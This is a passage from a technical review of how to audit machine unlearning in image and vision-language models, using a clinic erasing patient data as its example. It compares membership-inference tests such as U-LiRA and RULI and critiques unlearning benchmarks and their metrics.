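With a single threshold on the score, the ordinary X-ray would look like the most likely member, because any competent model does well on it. The third X-ray would look the least likely, although its score of −0.5 is suspiciously low because a retrained model would usually do better on that image.

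Using a single threshold for all images can greatly reduce the test's power. Suppose that unlearning leaves every image's score 1 point too high, that the images' average scores vary with a standard deviation of 5, and that each image's score varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a combined standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 1^2}$, or about 5.1, and a single threshold is right about 54% of the time. A separate threshold for each image removes the variation between images and is right about 69% of the time. If unlearning instead leaves half the images' scores 1 point too high and half 1 point too low, the single threshold is barely better than guessing, while the separate thresholds are still right about 69% of the time.

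U-LiRA compares scores for the same image across different models, so a difference in date or source between two groups of images can't produce the separation in scores. Such differences spoil many membership results.

The attack depends on matching the unlearning method closely. *WARP* (2025) calls the attack adaptive because its shadow models use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the audited model. The clinic or its auditor would know those settings, but an outsider might not.

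U-LiRA's assumption that scores are normally distributed can also fail. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned models' scores form two peaks but have nearly the same overall mean and spread as the retrained models' scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the distributions' shape from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. A developer could therefore do well against standard U-LiRA, deliberately or by accident, without removing much of the data's influence.

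Triantafillou and colleagues used another per-example test to judge a 2023 competition in which 1,121 teams tried to make an age-prediction model forget some of the people whose faces it had been trained on. For each forgotten face, they tried many threshold rules for separating unlearned from retrained models and kept the one that gave the highest ε. Some rules used two thresholds, because certain methods produced scores with a similar average to the retrained models' scores but less spread. Picking the best of many rules on a limited number of models can inflate ε by chance, so these estimates are more useful for comparing methods than as proven lower bounds.

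### What U-LiRA found after unlearning

For their main experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small training photographs, which are divided into ten classes. They unlearned 40 different forget sets from each model, each containing 200 images, all from one class, which made 10,240 unlearning runs. Half of the resulting models served as shadow models and half as targets. For each image in the class, there were 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

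Before unlearning, the population attack and U-LiRA were equally accurate, at more than 78%. After unlearning with the two best methods, the population attack was less than 55% accurate. One of these methods, SCRUB, pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions about the same. The other, labelled SPARSITY in the paper, continues training on the retain set with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero.

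The attacker's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large with U-LiRA as with the population attack. If the population attack was right 55% of the time, U-LiRA would be right roughly 60% to 65% of the time. Both unlearning methods had removed a good part of the signal, but much less than the usual test suggested.

The averages hide large differences between images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before. Results for a single image also varied between runs. For one image with well-separated score distributions, the researchers trained 100 target models that differed only in the order of the training data, and U-LiRA did not classify ten of them as having unlearned it. A clinic that gets a low membership probability from its one deployed model may therefore just have been lucky. The test is more informative about an unlearning method applied many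 times than about one finished model.

These classifiers were easy to attack. They were trained for more than 80 epochs without data augmentation, the usual practice of varying the images during training, and reached only 73% accuracy on new images. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, much of the original LiRA's advantage disappears when developers limit overfitting or start from a pretrained model, as the clinic does. The gap between the two kinds of attack may therefore be smaller on a well-trained medical VLM, but this would need to be measured.

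Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this to justify using the attack that needs less compute when the aim is only to show that one version of a method beats another. That is reasonable for development, provided the attack detects the data before unlearning. It doesn't help a clinic decide whether the remaining leakage is acceptable, because that attack gets the amount of leakage wrong.

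### A language model, and unlearning past the target

Hayes and colleagues also tested a language model, which is closer to the clinic's model because it writes text and starts from a pretrained base. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 for 15 epochs on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 examples of their own, in three groups of 100. The first group was random strings, the second revealed private facts such as an invented person's salary, and the third gave false answers to simple questions. The model memorised all three groups. The researchers then made it unlearn one group at a time over ten epochs, either by raising the loss on that group or by continuing to train on everything else.

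U-LiRA was still correct at least 80% of the time on false answers and close to that on private facts, while the population attack again made unlearning look more effective than it was. On the random strings, the results depended most on how long unlearning ran. After two epochs of unlearning, the models' scores overlapped heavily with those of models that had never seen the strings. With further unlearning, the loss on the strings rose well above that of models that had never seen them, and U-LiRA could identify the strings as easily as before.

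The researchers tried to prevent this by no longer unlearning a string once its loss exceeded the average for models that had never seen it. The loss on many strings kept rising anyway, probably because unlearning the others raised the model's loss on random strings in general. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. A clinic that makes a model unlearn several patients' reports together could have the same problem, since the reports resemble each other much more than they resemble other text.

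The choice of comparison models probably raises these figures. The comparison models had trained on none of the 300 special examples, while the unlearned models had trained on all of them and unlearned only 100. True retain-only models would have trained on the other 200. Part of the difference that U-LiRA detected may come from those 200 examples, especially as each group was unusual and the whole fine-tuning set was small.

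### The patients who stay in the training data

Unlearning one patient's data can make other patients more vulnerable to membership inference. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA's membership probability for retained images before and after unlearning. The probability rose for nearly 70% of the images with NegGrad+, and for more than half with SCRUB and SPARSITY. Small random changes alone would raise it for about half, so the NegGrad+ result is the clearest. A likely cause is that many methods train further on the retain set to repair the damage from unlearning, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise that set.

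Full retraining may not solve this. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) removed a random 10% of the training examples by retraining and used LiRA to measure the effect on the rest. Many of the retained examples became easier to identify. Each remaining example may have more influence in a smaller training set, particularly if its closest neighbours were removed.

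For an audit, this means checking three groups of patients: those whose records the clinic unlearned, those whose records it kept, and those whose records it never had. Hayes and colleagues extended U-LiRA to three groups by adding a third score distribution. Retained images stayed easy to recognise, and most errors were mix-ups between forgotten and unseen images. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds a population attack for the same three-way problem and mentions a per-example version as a possible extension.

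### Measuring privacy and efficacy separately

An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without revealing whose data it unlearned. Suppose an image scores 3 on average under retrained models and 2 under unlearned models, whether or not the unlearned models ever trained on it. Someone who sees only the unlearned model can't infer membership from the score. The difference would still be noticeable in a comparison with retrained models, because the unlearning method has lowered the model's confidence in general.

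Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA mixes these two cases. U-LiRA compares a score from the unlearned model with scores from retrained models. If the unlearning method shifts all scores, even an image that was never in the training data can score differently from how it does on the retrained models. Their framework, RULI, runs two tests. The privacy test compares images a model has unlearned with images it never trained on, using unlearned models for both. The efficacy test compares an image's score from an unlearned model with its score from a model trained without it. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) similarly separates fixed-model audits from fixed-data audits.

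RULI also changes which images the auditor tests. Most images in a dataset are hard to identify even before unlearning, so a random forget set mostly contains images that were never at risk. Naderloui and colleagues first used LiRA to find images that models memorise strongly. They then unlearned these together with ordinary images and measured privacy only on the memorised ones. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for SCRUB and a sparsity method like the one above. Each cell gives the attack's accuracy and its true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

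| Test | Images tested | SCRUB | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, one class | 53.8%, 1.1% | 50.2%, 0.5% |
| RULI, privacy | Random, one class | 53.3%, 1.7% | 51.7%, 1.4% |
| U-LiRA | Strongly memorised | 62.8%, 8.6% | 55.7%, 1.6% |
| RULI, privacy | Strongly memorised | 65.5%, 11.8% | 54.4%, 1.4% |
| RULI, efficacy | Memorised and ordinary | 67.4%, 8.8% | 81.1%, 23.3% |

The choice of test images affects the results more than the choice of attack. Testing memorised images raised U-LiRA's true-positive rate on SCRUB from 1.1% to 8.6%, and switching to RULI added only another 3.2 points. On the sparsity method, RULI's privacy test did slightly worse than U-LiRA. The comparison also uses the RULI team's reimplementation of U-LiRA.

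The sparsity method shows why the privacy and efficacy tests should be kept separate. It hides membership almost as well as retraining does, but the efficacy test identifies its output 81.1% of the time.

RULI's efficacy test isn't a perfect check against the retain-only standard either. Its comparison model was trained without the image being tested, but it hasn't undergone unlearning, so its training still includes the other images in the forget set. Putting these rates into the formula for ε would therefore give only a rough figure.

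Testing the most exposed examples suits the EDPB's worst-case standard, but finding them reliably is harder. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the set of examples LiRA identifies at very low false-positive rates changes from run to run, while its ranking of examples is more stable. An auditor should therefore average the ranking over several runs and test a generous share of the examples at the top.

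Naderloui and colleagues found that unlearning also reduced accuracy on retained images. On the most memorised images in the retain set, the retrained CIFAR-10 model was 96% accurate, while models produced by the four unlearning methods they tested averaged 65%. The clinical equivalent would be a model that gets worse at recognising rare diseases after an unrelated patient asks for their data to be erased.

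Their test closest to the clinic's situation used a pretrained vision transformer, an image classifier. They fine-tuned it for just two epochs on TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, then used SCRUB to unlearn some of the images. RULI identified 10.9% of the strongly memorised forgotten images at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 1.0% for a population attack. For randomly chosen forgotten images, the figures were 6.0% and 1.0%. Each test had only 250 unseen images, so a 1% rate means two or three false positives, and the exact percentages are uncertain.

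### The cost of a per-example test for a fine-tuned VLM

Per-example attacks need a lot of compute to train shadow models, so researchers often train fewer. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) still treats U-LiRA as the strongest per-example benchmark for unlearning, but uses five forget sets per base model instead of 40, which gives 1,280 unlearned models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports "U-LiRA" results from three shadow models that unlearned a class and three that were trained without it. It also uses statistics per class rather than per example, so the test is closer to a population attack despite its name.

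RULI needs fewer models because each one serves several purposes. In a set of 90 shadow models, every target example is unlearned in 30, retained in 30 and absent from 30. For 1,200 targets, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. They doubt that even RULI is practical for large language models.

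Each shadow model takes much less compute with LoRA. Khan and colleagues' recipe fits on one consumer graphics card and uses 1,000 training examples, eight epochs of fine-tuning and one epoch of unlearning. Each shadow model would process at most about 9,000 examples, so 90 shadow models would process at most about 810,000. At an assumed speed of two examples per second, that would take just under five days on one card. Testing a second unlearning method would add only about half a day, because it could start from the same fine-tuned models.

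The same arithmetic makes unlearning hard to justify for such a small model. Fine-tuning one retain-only adapter from the base model means processing about 8,000 examples, which takes a little over an hour at that speed. The clinic could do this for every erasure request and would then have no unlearning to audit. A per-example test makes more sense for a developer that fine-tunes on hundreds of thousands of records and expects many requests. But training the shadow models would take correspondingly more compute, so the developer might have to test the method on a smaller dataset and hope that the result carries over.

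Some of the shadow models may be replaceable with models that take less compute. The base model, which Ran and colleagues used as a reference, needs no further training, but comparing with it would overstate how much information about the patient remains, because it also lacks everything learned from the retained patients. To replace the retain-only shadow models, an auditor could try generating comparison models from a single fine-tuning run, as LIBRA does, after checking that they vary as much as independently trained ones. The unlearned shadow models would still require real unlearning runs.

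No one appears to have published a full per-example test of an unlearned VLM that writes answers. Khan and colleagues came close, with 234 unlearned models, but they trained only one retain-only adapter for each combination of model and dataset. U-LiRA requires an estimate of how much each example's score varies between retraining runs, and a single adapter gives only one score per example. Khan and colleagues did not run any per-example attacks, and they note that such attacks might behave differently from theirs.

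An unlearning test for the clinic should count all of a patient's scans as one example. If each scan is counted separately, the models trained only on the retained data could still have learned about the patient from the other scans.

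## What leakage tests show about unlearned vision-language models

Without a full per-example test of an unlearned VLM, researchers have used simpler scores, mostly on models fine-tuned on invented people or quiz questions. These scores often give conflicting results about which unlearning methods work, partly because they measure different things and partly because researchers applied the methods at different strengths.

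### A benchmark of invented people

In *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built FIUBench, a benchmark that imitates requests for erasure. They randomly paired 400 computer-generated faces with entries from collections of health and crime records, and gave each fictitious person an address, a phone number, a job and an income. GPT-4o then wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each person, 8,000 in all. One question is which medication the person in the picture took in hospital.

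A face doesn't reveal someone's medication, so a model can only get that information from training. As a check, the researchers tested LLaVA on 100 of the faces before any fine-tuning, and its answers contained 3.4% of the keywords in the correct answers. They count unlearning as successful if the model loses the facts linked to a face. It should still be able to describe the face, since whoever asks can already see it.

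They fine-tuned two VLMs from 2024, LLaVA-Phi (3 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-Vision (11 billion), for ten epochs. They then made each model unlearn 20 people (5% of the total) and their 400 question–answer pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned retain-only models on the other 380 people.

### How the methods change a model

The benchmark covers four unlearning methods, all of which continue training with a different loss. If $L(D)$ is the average loss on a dataset $D$, the methods minimise the following:

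| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $-L(D_f)$ |
| Gradient difference | $-L(D_f) + L(D_r)$ |
| KL minimisation | $-L(D_f) + \text{KL}(D_r)$ |
| Refusal training | $L(D_{\text{refuse}}) + L(D_r)$ |

Gradient ascent makes the true answers in the forget set less probable. The loss has no upper limit, so training for too long can ruin the model. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by also training the model to lower its loss on retained examples. KL minimisation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to penalise any change in the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set.

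Refusal training, which Ma and colleagues call preference optimisation, replaces every answer in the forget set with a sentence such as "I cannot answer that." This only makes the model more likely to start with a refusal, and never directly lowers the probability of the true medication.

Later studies test other methods. Negative preference optimisation is a gentler form of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates on an example once its loss is well above its original value. Random labelling trains the model on wrong answers. MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. MMUnlearner updates only the weights most closely tied to the forgotten material, in the language part of the model, the vision part or both. RMU moves the model's internal activations on forgotten examples towards a random vector.

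### Refusals with a high Min-K% score

The table shows results for LLaVA-Phi. Utility is an average of four measures of how well the model still answers questions about retained people and general images. The keyword column gives the share of keywords from the true answers that appear in the model's answers about forgotten people.

The last column comes from a statistical test. For each forgotten question, the researchers compared the probability of a reworded true answer with the probabilities of three false ones. They then tested whether these comparisons had the same distribution as in the retain-only model. A log p-value near zero means the test found no difference, and a strongly negative one means it found a clear difference.

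| Model | Utility | Keywords | Min-K% score | Log p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only | 88.6 | 13.3 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | −0.03 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 12.6 | −5.8 |
| KL minimisation | 78.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 | −21.7 |
| Refusal training | 64.5 | 6.9 | 64.2 | −4.7 |

The refusal-trained model's answers reveal less private knowledge than the retain-only model's. This held when the questions were reworded, with a keyword score of 6.8. But the refusal-trained model's Min-K% score is five times that of the retain-only model. Ma and colleagues conclude that refusal training hides private knowledge without removing it. Llama-3.2-Vision showed the same pattern, with a keyword score of 0.3 and a Min-K% score of 42.3, compared with a Min-K% score of 12.2 for its retain-only model.

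Gradient ascent has the opposite problem. It matches the retain-only model on every measure of forgetting, but its utility is less than half as high. It makes the model forget nearly everyone else along with the 20 people who asked to be forgotten. When GPT-4o mini graded answers about retained people, the retain-only model scored 83.3 out of 100 and the gradient-ascent model scored 10.0.

The benchmark's overall forgetting score can't detect such damage. It combines the rescaled statistical test $\hat{S}_{\text{KS}}$, the keyword score $S_{\text{EM}}$, the Min-K% score $S_{\text{MIA}}$ and the keyword score on reworded questions $S_{\text{APE}}$, each as a fraction of 1:

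$$S = 0.5\,\hat{S}_{\text{KS}} + 0.15(1 - S_{\text{EM}}) + 0.2(1 - S_{\text{MIA}}) + 0.15(1 - S_{\text{APE}})$$

On Llama, the gradient-ascent model scored 93.2%, almost the same as the retain-only model's 93.4%, although its utility was only 11.7, compared with 85.3. The formula also gives a higher score to a model that falls below the retain-only model on the last three terms, and an attacker could notice that gap.

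The benchmark also includes a method for developers who have kept a person's details but not the original question-answer pairs. It performs gradient ascent on descriptions that GPT-4o writes from those details. Utility stayed at 73.5, but the Min-K% score was still 50.1. A clinic that wants to be able to make its model unlearn data should therefore keep a record of the exact examples it trained on, although this conflicts with the aim of erasing them.

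Small forget sets seemed the hardest to unlearn, possibly only because the training schedule gave them too few updates. The methods process 128 examples per update, so if they always ran for eight epochs, unlearning 1% of the people would take about 8 updates, 5% about 25 and 10% about 50.

### Which tokens the score covers

Ma and colleagues compute Min-K% only on the forget set, so although they call it a membership inference attack, at best it measures memorisation. Without non-members, they can't calculate a false-positive rate or an AUC, so the test can't show how often an attacker would be right.

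Whether it does so depends on the text being scored. They compute it on the tokens of the "generated answer" but don't specify whether that means the stored true answer or the model's own reply. The refusal-trained model usually replies with a refusal. It was just trained for eight epochs to produce refusals, so it should give them high probabilities whether or not it retains information about the medication.

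A rough calculation suggests that the 64.2 comes from refusals. Min-K% is an average log-probability, which can't be positive, so the published scores must be on another scale. They look like probabilities in per cent. Suppose that the stored answer has 15 tokens, that K is 20, and that the model remembers the answer perfectly and gives every token after the first a probability of 0.95. Refusal training has cut the probability of the first token to 0.01, because the model now wants to start with "I cannot". The three least likely tokens then give

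$$\exp\left(\frac{\ln 0.01 + 2\ln 0.95}{3}\right) = 0.21$$

or a score of 21. To reach 64.2, the first token would need a probability of about 0.29, which is high for a model that almost always refuses.

The statistical test gives better evidence that some of the information meant to be forgotten remains after refusal training. It compares true and false answers that begin in similar ways, so a general preference for refusing largely cancels out. The refusal-trained models still differed clearly from the retain-only ones, with log p-values of −4.7 and −12.0. However, the test doesn't show the direction of the difference, which general damage to the model could also cause.

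An auditor could settle the question by supplying the start of the true answer, "The person in the image was prescribed", and comparing the probability of the real drug with those of other drugs. Repeating this test on the retain-only model would show how much of any preference for the real drug comes from the person's own record.

### The same people, with the opposite result

Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models*, reran the benchmark on Llama-3.2-Vision with a more realistic request. The model had to forget forty people's health and criminal records but retain their names and jobs. The forget set contained 544 questions, and the same faces also appeared in the retain set.

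| Model | Keywords | Min-K% score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on everyone | 39.7 | 43.3 |
| Retain-only | 15.8 | 16.8 |
| Instruction to refuse, no training | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| Refusal training | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| CAGUL | 1.7 | 14.9 |

Here refusal training has the lowest Min-K% score in the table, far below the retain-only model. In the original benchmark, its score was more than three times as high. The two studies used the same base model and nearly the same method, and both found that the model hardly ever gave the true answer. The different forget sets may explain some of the contrast. A simpler explanation is that Bhaila and colleagues scored the stored answers. The model scored only 0.79 before fine-tuning, which would be very low for text it had generated itself.

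If so, the two results are compatible, and neither shows whether the private facts are gone from the model. The first would mostly measure how confident the model is in its refusals, and the second would mostly measure how unlikely the model is to start a true answer.

Bhaila and colleagues' method, CAGUL, leaves the VLM's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks whether the face in the image belongs to someone who requested removal. If it does, a second small network alters the 200 image tokens, out of 6,404, that receive the least attention from the model. This steers the model towards refusing private questions. The method trains fewer weights than the alternatives and preserves general performance.

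This could be a reasonable safeguard for a clinic that only offers the model as a service. But anyone who copied the weights and left out the two added networks would have the original fine-tuned model, with its Min-K% score of 43.3. The classifier also creates a new risk, because it recognises people who asked to be forgotten.

The researchers treat lower scores as better and note that most of the methods score lower than retraining. By the retain-only standard, scoring lower than retraining is a fault, and CAGUL's 14.9 is the best result in the table because it is closest to retraining's 16.8. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

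### Turning the score into an attack

*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in ten languages, shows how to make Min-K% a real membership test for text-only models. It treats the forgotten questions as members and unseen questions in the same language as non-members, then calculates an AUC. It also warns against reading an AUC below 0.5 as weaker leakage, because an attacker can reverse the rule used to tell members from non-members.

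*KUDA* (2026) adds a comparison with the retrained model. Methods such as gradient ascent deliberately raise the loss, which distorts raw scores, so the researchers convert the scores to an AUC and measure its difference from the retrained model's AUC. A difference near zero means members are about as easy to detect as they would be after retraining. The same calculation would work for a VLM, provided the unseen people came from the same source as the forgotten ones.

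### Checks on the data, the scorer and the code

Any of these scores can mislead if something went wrong before unlearning started. Khan and colleagues designed their audit, which produced the 234 unlearned VLMs mentioned earlier, around three checks that an experiment must pass before anyone interprets its results.

They first check that the model memorised the forget set and that no forgotten question has a copy in the retain set. For the first condition, the model's accuracy on the forget set must be at least 15 percentage points above that of the retain-only model. MMBench, a popular set of image questions, fails the second condition if researchers split it at random, because its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions, repeated with the answer options in a different order. In a random sample of 1,000 rows, about half of the forgotten questions had a copy in the retain set,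 so the model was learning questions it was supposed to forget.

MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented personal profiles, did not meet the memorisation requirement. With the audit's training recipe, the fine-tuned model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the retain-only model answered 6.2%. That leaves a 12.7-point range for comparing unlearning methods, and chance alone can easily move a score on 100 questions by 4 points.

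The scoring rule also has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One lenient rule accepts a multiple-choice answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in the text. When the prompt didn't list the options, the untrained model scored 87% under this rule with the correct letter as the key and 84% with a deliberately wrong one. On properly trained models, the rule shrank the memorisation gap on MMBench from 18 points to 4, and a researcher using it would have concluded there was nothing to unlearn.

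The researchers checked the code by planting two mistakes, neither of which produced an error message. A correct run raised accuracy on the forget set by 31 points more than on unseen questions. Training for one epoch instead of eight reduced this difference to 2 points, and computing the loss on the whole prompt instead of only the answer removed it.

The one-epoch result should be interpreted carefully, because a clinic might train for a single epoch on purpose. Accuracy barely changed in this test, but the per-example attack LIBRA identified many invoices after one epoch of fine-tuning. A model can therefore show little sign of memorisation on this test and still leak membership.

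### How far 234 models were from retraining

The main study applied six unlearning methods to three VLMs of the LLaVA family: gradient ascent, gradient difference, negative preference optimisation, random labelling, SalUn, and further training on the retain set. SalUn is a version of random labelling that changes only the most relevant half of the LoRA weights. Khan and colleagues ran each method at three learning rates.

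They judged the results by accuracy on the forget set (FA) and on the retain set (RA). The distance from an unlearned model $u$ to the retain-only model $r$ is

$$D = |\text{FA}_u - \text{FA}_r| + |\text{RA}_u - \text{RA}_r|$$

On MMBench, the retain-only LLaVA had an FA of 0.81 and an RA of 0.96. The original model had an FA of 0.99 and an RA of 0.95, so its distance from the retain-only model, the sum of the two absolute differences, was 0.19. An unlearned model with an FA of 0.30 and an RA of 0.50 would appear to have forgotten a lot, but its distance would be 0.97, which is worse than the original model's distance without any unlearning.

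Such damage was common, with accuracy on the retain set falling below 70% in 64 of the 234 models. Among these 64, the models with the lowest forget accuracy were the furthest from the retain-only model. Among the other 170, models with lower forget accuracy were generally closer to it. Random labelling had the lowest forget accuracy on LLaVA at every learning rate, and at the highest rate it was also the furthest from the retain-only model, with a distance of 1.49 on MMBench.

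The membership attack did not track the distance at all reliably. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate forgotten from unseen questions using the model's confidence, and converted its accuracy into a membership advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = 2\left|\frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2} - 0.5\right|$$

The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of non-members labeled correctly. The overall correlation reported earlier was −0.14, but it ranged from −0.41 to 0.30 across the five combinations of model and dataset. Leaving out the damaged models didn't help. The correlation was then −0.23, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.01.

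A lower advantage isn't necessarily better. As noted earlier, BakLLaVA's retain-only model had a higher advantage than its original model. The same was true of the Qwen-based model on MMBench, where the advantage was 0.13 for the retain-only model and 0.04 for the original. Ranking models by lowest advantage would therefore place an original model that answered every forget question correctly above one that never saw those questions.

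Random errors can only push the advantage up from zero, because the formula takes an absolute value. With 100 forgotten and 175 unseen questions, an attack no better than chance would still have an average advantage of about 0.05. The forgotten questions may also happen to be easier or harder than the unseen ones, so an attack could tell them apart in any model.

However, the low correlation doesn't prove that the attack mismeasures privacy. The distance $D$ is computed from two accuracies and doesn't measure membership. A model could match both accuracies and still respond differently to its former training examples than to new ones, which a good attack should detect. A fairer test would take an attack that detects the data before unlearning and compare its advantage on each unlearned model with its advantage on the retain-only model.

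Khan and colleagues also compared internal activations. Compared with the original model, 132 of the 170 undamaged models were closer to the retain-only model in accuracy, but 159 were further from it in activations. Khan and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that a model can match the retain-only model's scores without matching the model itself. But any extra training changes activations, and the original and retain-only models were trained with the same random seed, which may have kept them unusually close. Training a second retain-only model with another seed would show how much activations can differ between two equally valid models.

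### Forgotten answers that return when the options move

Some models had learned little more than a pattern tied to the order of the answer options. When the researchers rotated the options, the memorisation gap for LLaVA and BakLLaVA fell from around 20 points to between 5 and 11. To make LLaVA learn the content, they retrained it with each question's options in several orders. The gap then stayed at 14 points even when they tested it with a reversed order not used in training.

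When the unlearned models got a forgotten ScienceQA question wrong in the original order, they answered it correctly in every other order 25% of the time, compared with 6% for the retain-only model. On MMBench, the figures were 9% and 7%.

The ScienceQA result suggests that unlearning can block an answer in one format while leaving the knowledge in place, but the comparison rests on few questions. The retain-only model got 82 of the 100 questions right, so its 6% is one of the remaining 18, and the true rate could be as high as 27%.

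The two groups of questions also differ, because the retain-only model fails on questions that are hard for it, while an unlearned model also fails on easy ones that unlearning has disrupted. The unlearned model may answer these easy questions from general knowledge when the options change position. A better comparison would test the retain-only model on exactly the questions each unlearned model got wrong.

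*Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026), an earlier version of the audit, proposed a unified score. The later version keeps the measures separate, which is safer because they often conflict. The later version's evidence is still limited to one confidence-based attack, LoRA fine-tuning and multiple-choice questions. A model can reveal information in many more ways when it writes a radiology report than when it chooses between four letters.

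### Facts suppressed, person still identifiable

A model may stop answering questions about a patient's address and still recognise the patient. IDUnlearn-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built around their 60 invented people, tests for this with 4,860 questions that were not used in fine-tuning or unlearning. Depending on the question, the model must give a fact about a person, identify the person behind a fact or document, decide whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, or combine several clues about relationships to reach a conclusion.

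The table shows the results of unlearning five people with the version of MMUnlearner that changes only the model's language part. Each figure is the percentage of questions answered correctly. The questions are about the forgotten people in every column except the last.

| Qwen3-VL model | Facts | Identity | Same person | Relationships | Facts about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.5 | 20.9 | 0 | 24.4 | 9.5 |
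| 4B, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 70.0 | 100 | 71.1 | 100 |
| 4B, unlearned | 44.8 | 49.1 | 100 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| 8B, base | 8.1 | 13.6 | 0 | 28.9 | 7.7 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 71.1 | 100 |
| 8B, unlearned | 14.3 | 20.0 | 77.5 | 33.3 | 64.0 |

In the 4B model, unlearning more than halved the share of facts it could recall, but did not reduce the figure for questions about relationships, which rose from 71.1% to 75.6%, a difference of only two questions out of 45. The 8B model forgot more on most measures, but also lost over a third of its knowledge about people it was meant to remember.

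Leakage also depends on the direction of the question. Sun and colleagues tested person-fact pairs that the fine-tuned models could match in both directions. After unlearning, the 8B model could give the fact for 4% of the people but could still name the person for 60% of the facts. A Min-K% score on questions like "What is this person's address?" would miss the second kind of leak because it scores only the fact, not the person's name.

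The "same person" results are harder to interpret because the right answer is always yes. A model that answers yes more often scores higher even if it has retained no information about the people. On the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the score rose from 42.5% to 92.5% for forgotten people and from 34% to 74% for retained people. A general shift towards answering yes would explain much of that rise.

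On the 8B model, the score rose to 77.5% for forgotten people and fell from 52% to 30% for retained ones. If this pattern holds for more than five people, an outsider could use it to find out whom the developer removed. Adding pairs of different people to the test would show whether the model recognises anyone or just answers yes every time.

Some apparent leaks are ordinary guesses. The researchers found that gender and medication almost always survived unlearning, while ID numbers survived about 31% of the time. But 41 of the 60 people took no medication, so "none" is a good guess for anyone. The benchmark compares unlearned models with the base model and the fully fine-tuned one, but not with a model fine-tuned only on the retained data. Even that model might answer some relationship questions that the base model can't, because a forgotten person's relatives remain in the training data.

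In 16 of 20 comparisons, unlearning five people left more information about each of them than unlearning one person did. FIUBench found the reverse with its smallest forget set. Until someone varies the number of people and the number of updates separately, a clinic can't assume that a method tested on one patient will work for several, or that one tested on several will work for one.

### New pictures and fair tuning

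In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise FIUBench and several similar benchmarks for testing models on the same examples used for unlearning. An unlearning method can train a model to give wrong answers about the pictures in those examples without affecting the information the model holds about the person. Their benchmark, GEMMU, uses one set of pictures for unlearning and different pictures of the same subjects for testing. Forgetting and retention both often looked better on the training pictures than on the new ones, and the gap was larger for questions with images than for text-only questions.

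For the clinic, an audit that reuses only the X-ray from the erasure request could miss what the model still does with the patient's next scan. The audit should also include scans of that patient that the unlearning method never used.

GEMMU tests unlearning on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models learned about before any fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned models on invented people and landmarks. This fine-tuned knowledge dropped sharply within the first epoch of unlearning, while the older knowledge faded much more slowly.

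They offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Under certain assumptions, forgetting older knowledge must cost the model some of its other knowledge:

$$\text{cost} \ge \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the score on the forgotten subject has to fall, and $K$ limits how fast it can fall as the weights change. The constant $\mu$ sets how quickly damage to other knowledge grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small change in the weights could improve that knowledge. With $K = 1$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the minimum damage is 0.15 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.80 for $\gamma = 2$. The result assumes that damage grows with the square of the change in weights, which Chew and colleagues admit is a strong assumption.

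They point out that a developer can always return to the base model to remove fine-tuned knowledge, without losing anything. This does keep what the model knew before fine-tuning, but the clinic would lose everything it had trained the model to do, so in practice it also faces a trade-off.

Comparisons between methods also depend on the learning rate. On LLaVA, RMU clearly beat KL minimisation at a rate of $10^{-5}$, but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Khan and colleagues similarly found that methods that ranked high at their lowest rate tended to rank low at their highest. A paper that tests every method at one shared rate may therefore show only which method suits that rate. GEMMU tunes each method separately, and two of the older and simpler methods, gradient difference and SCRUB, performed best.

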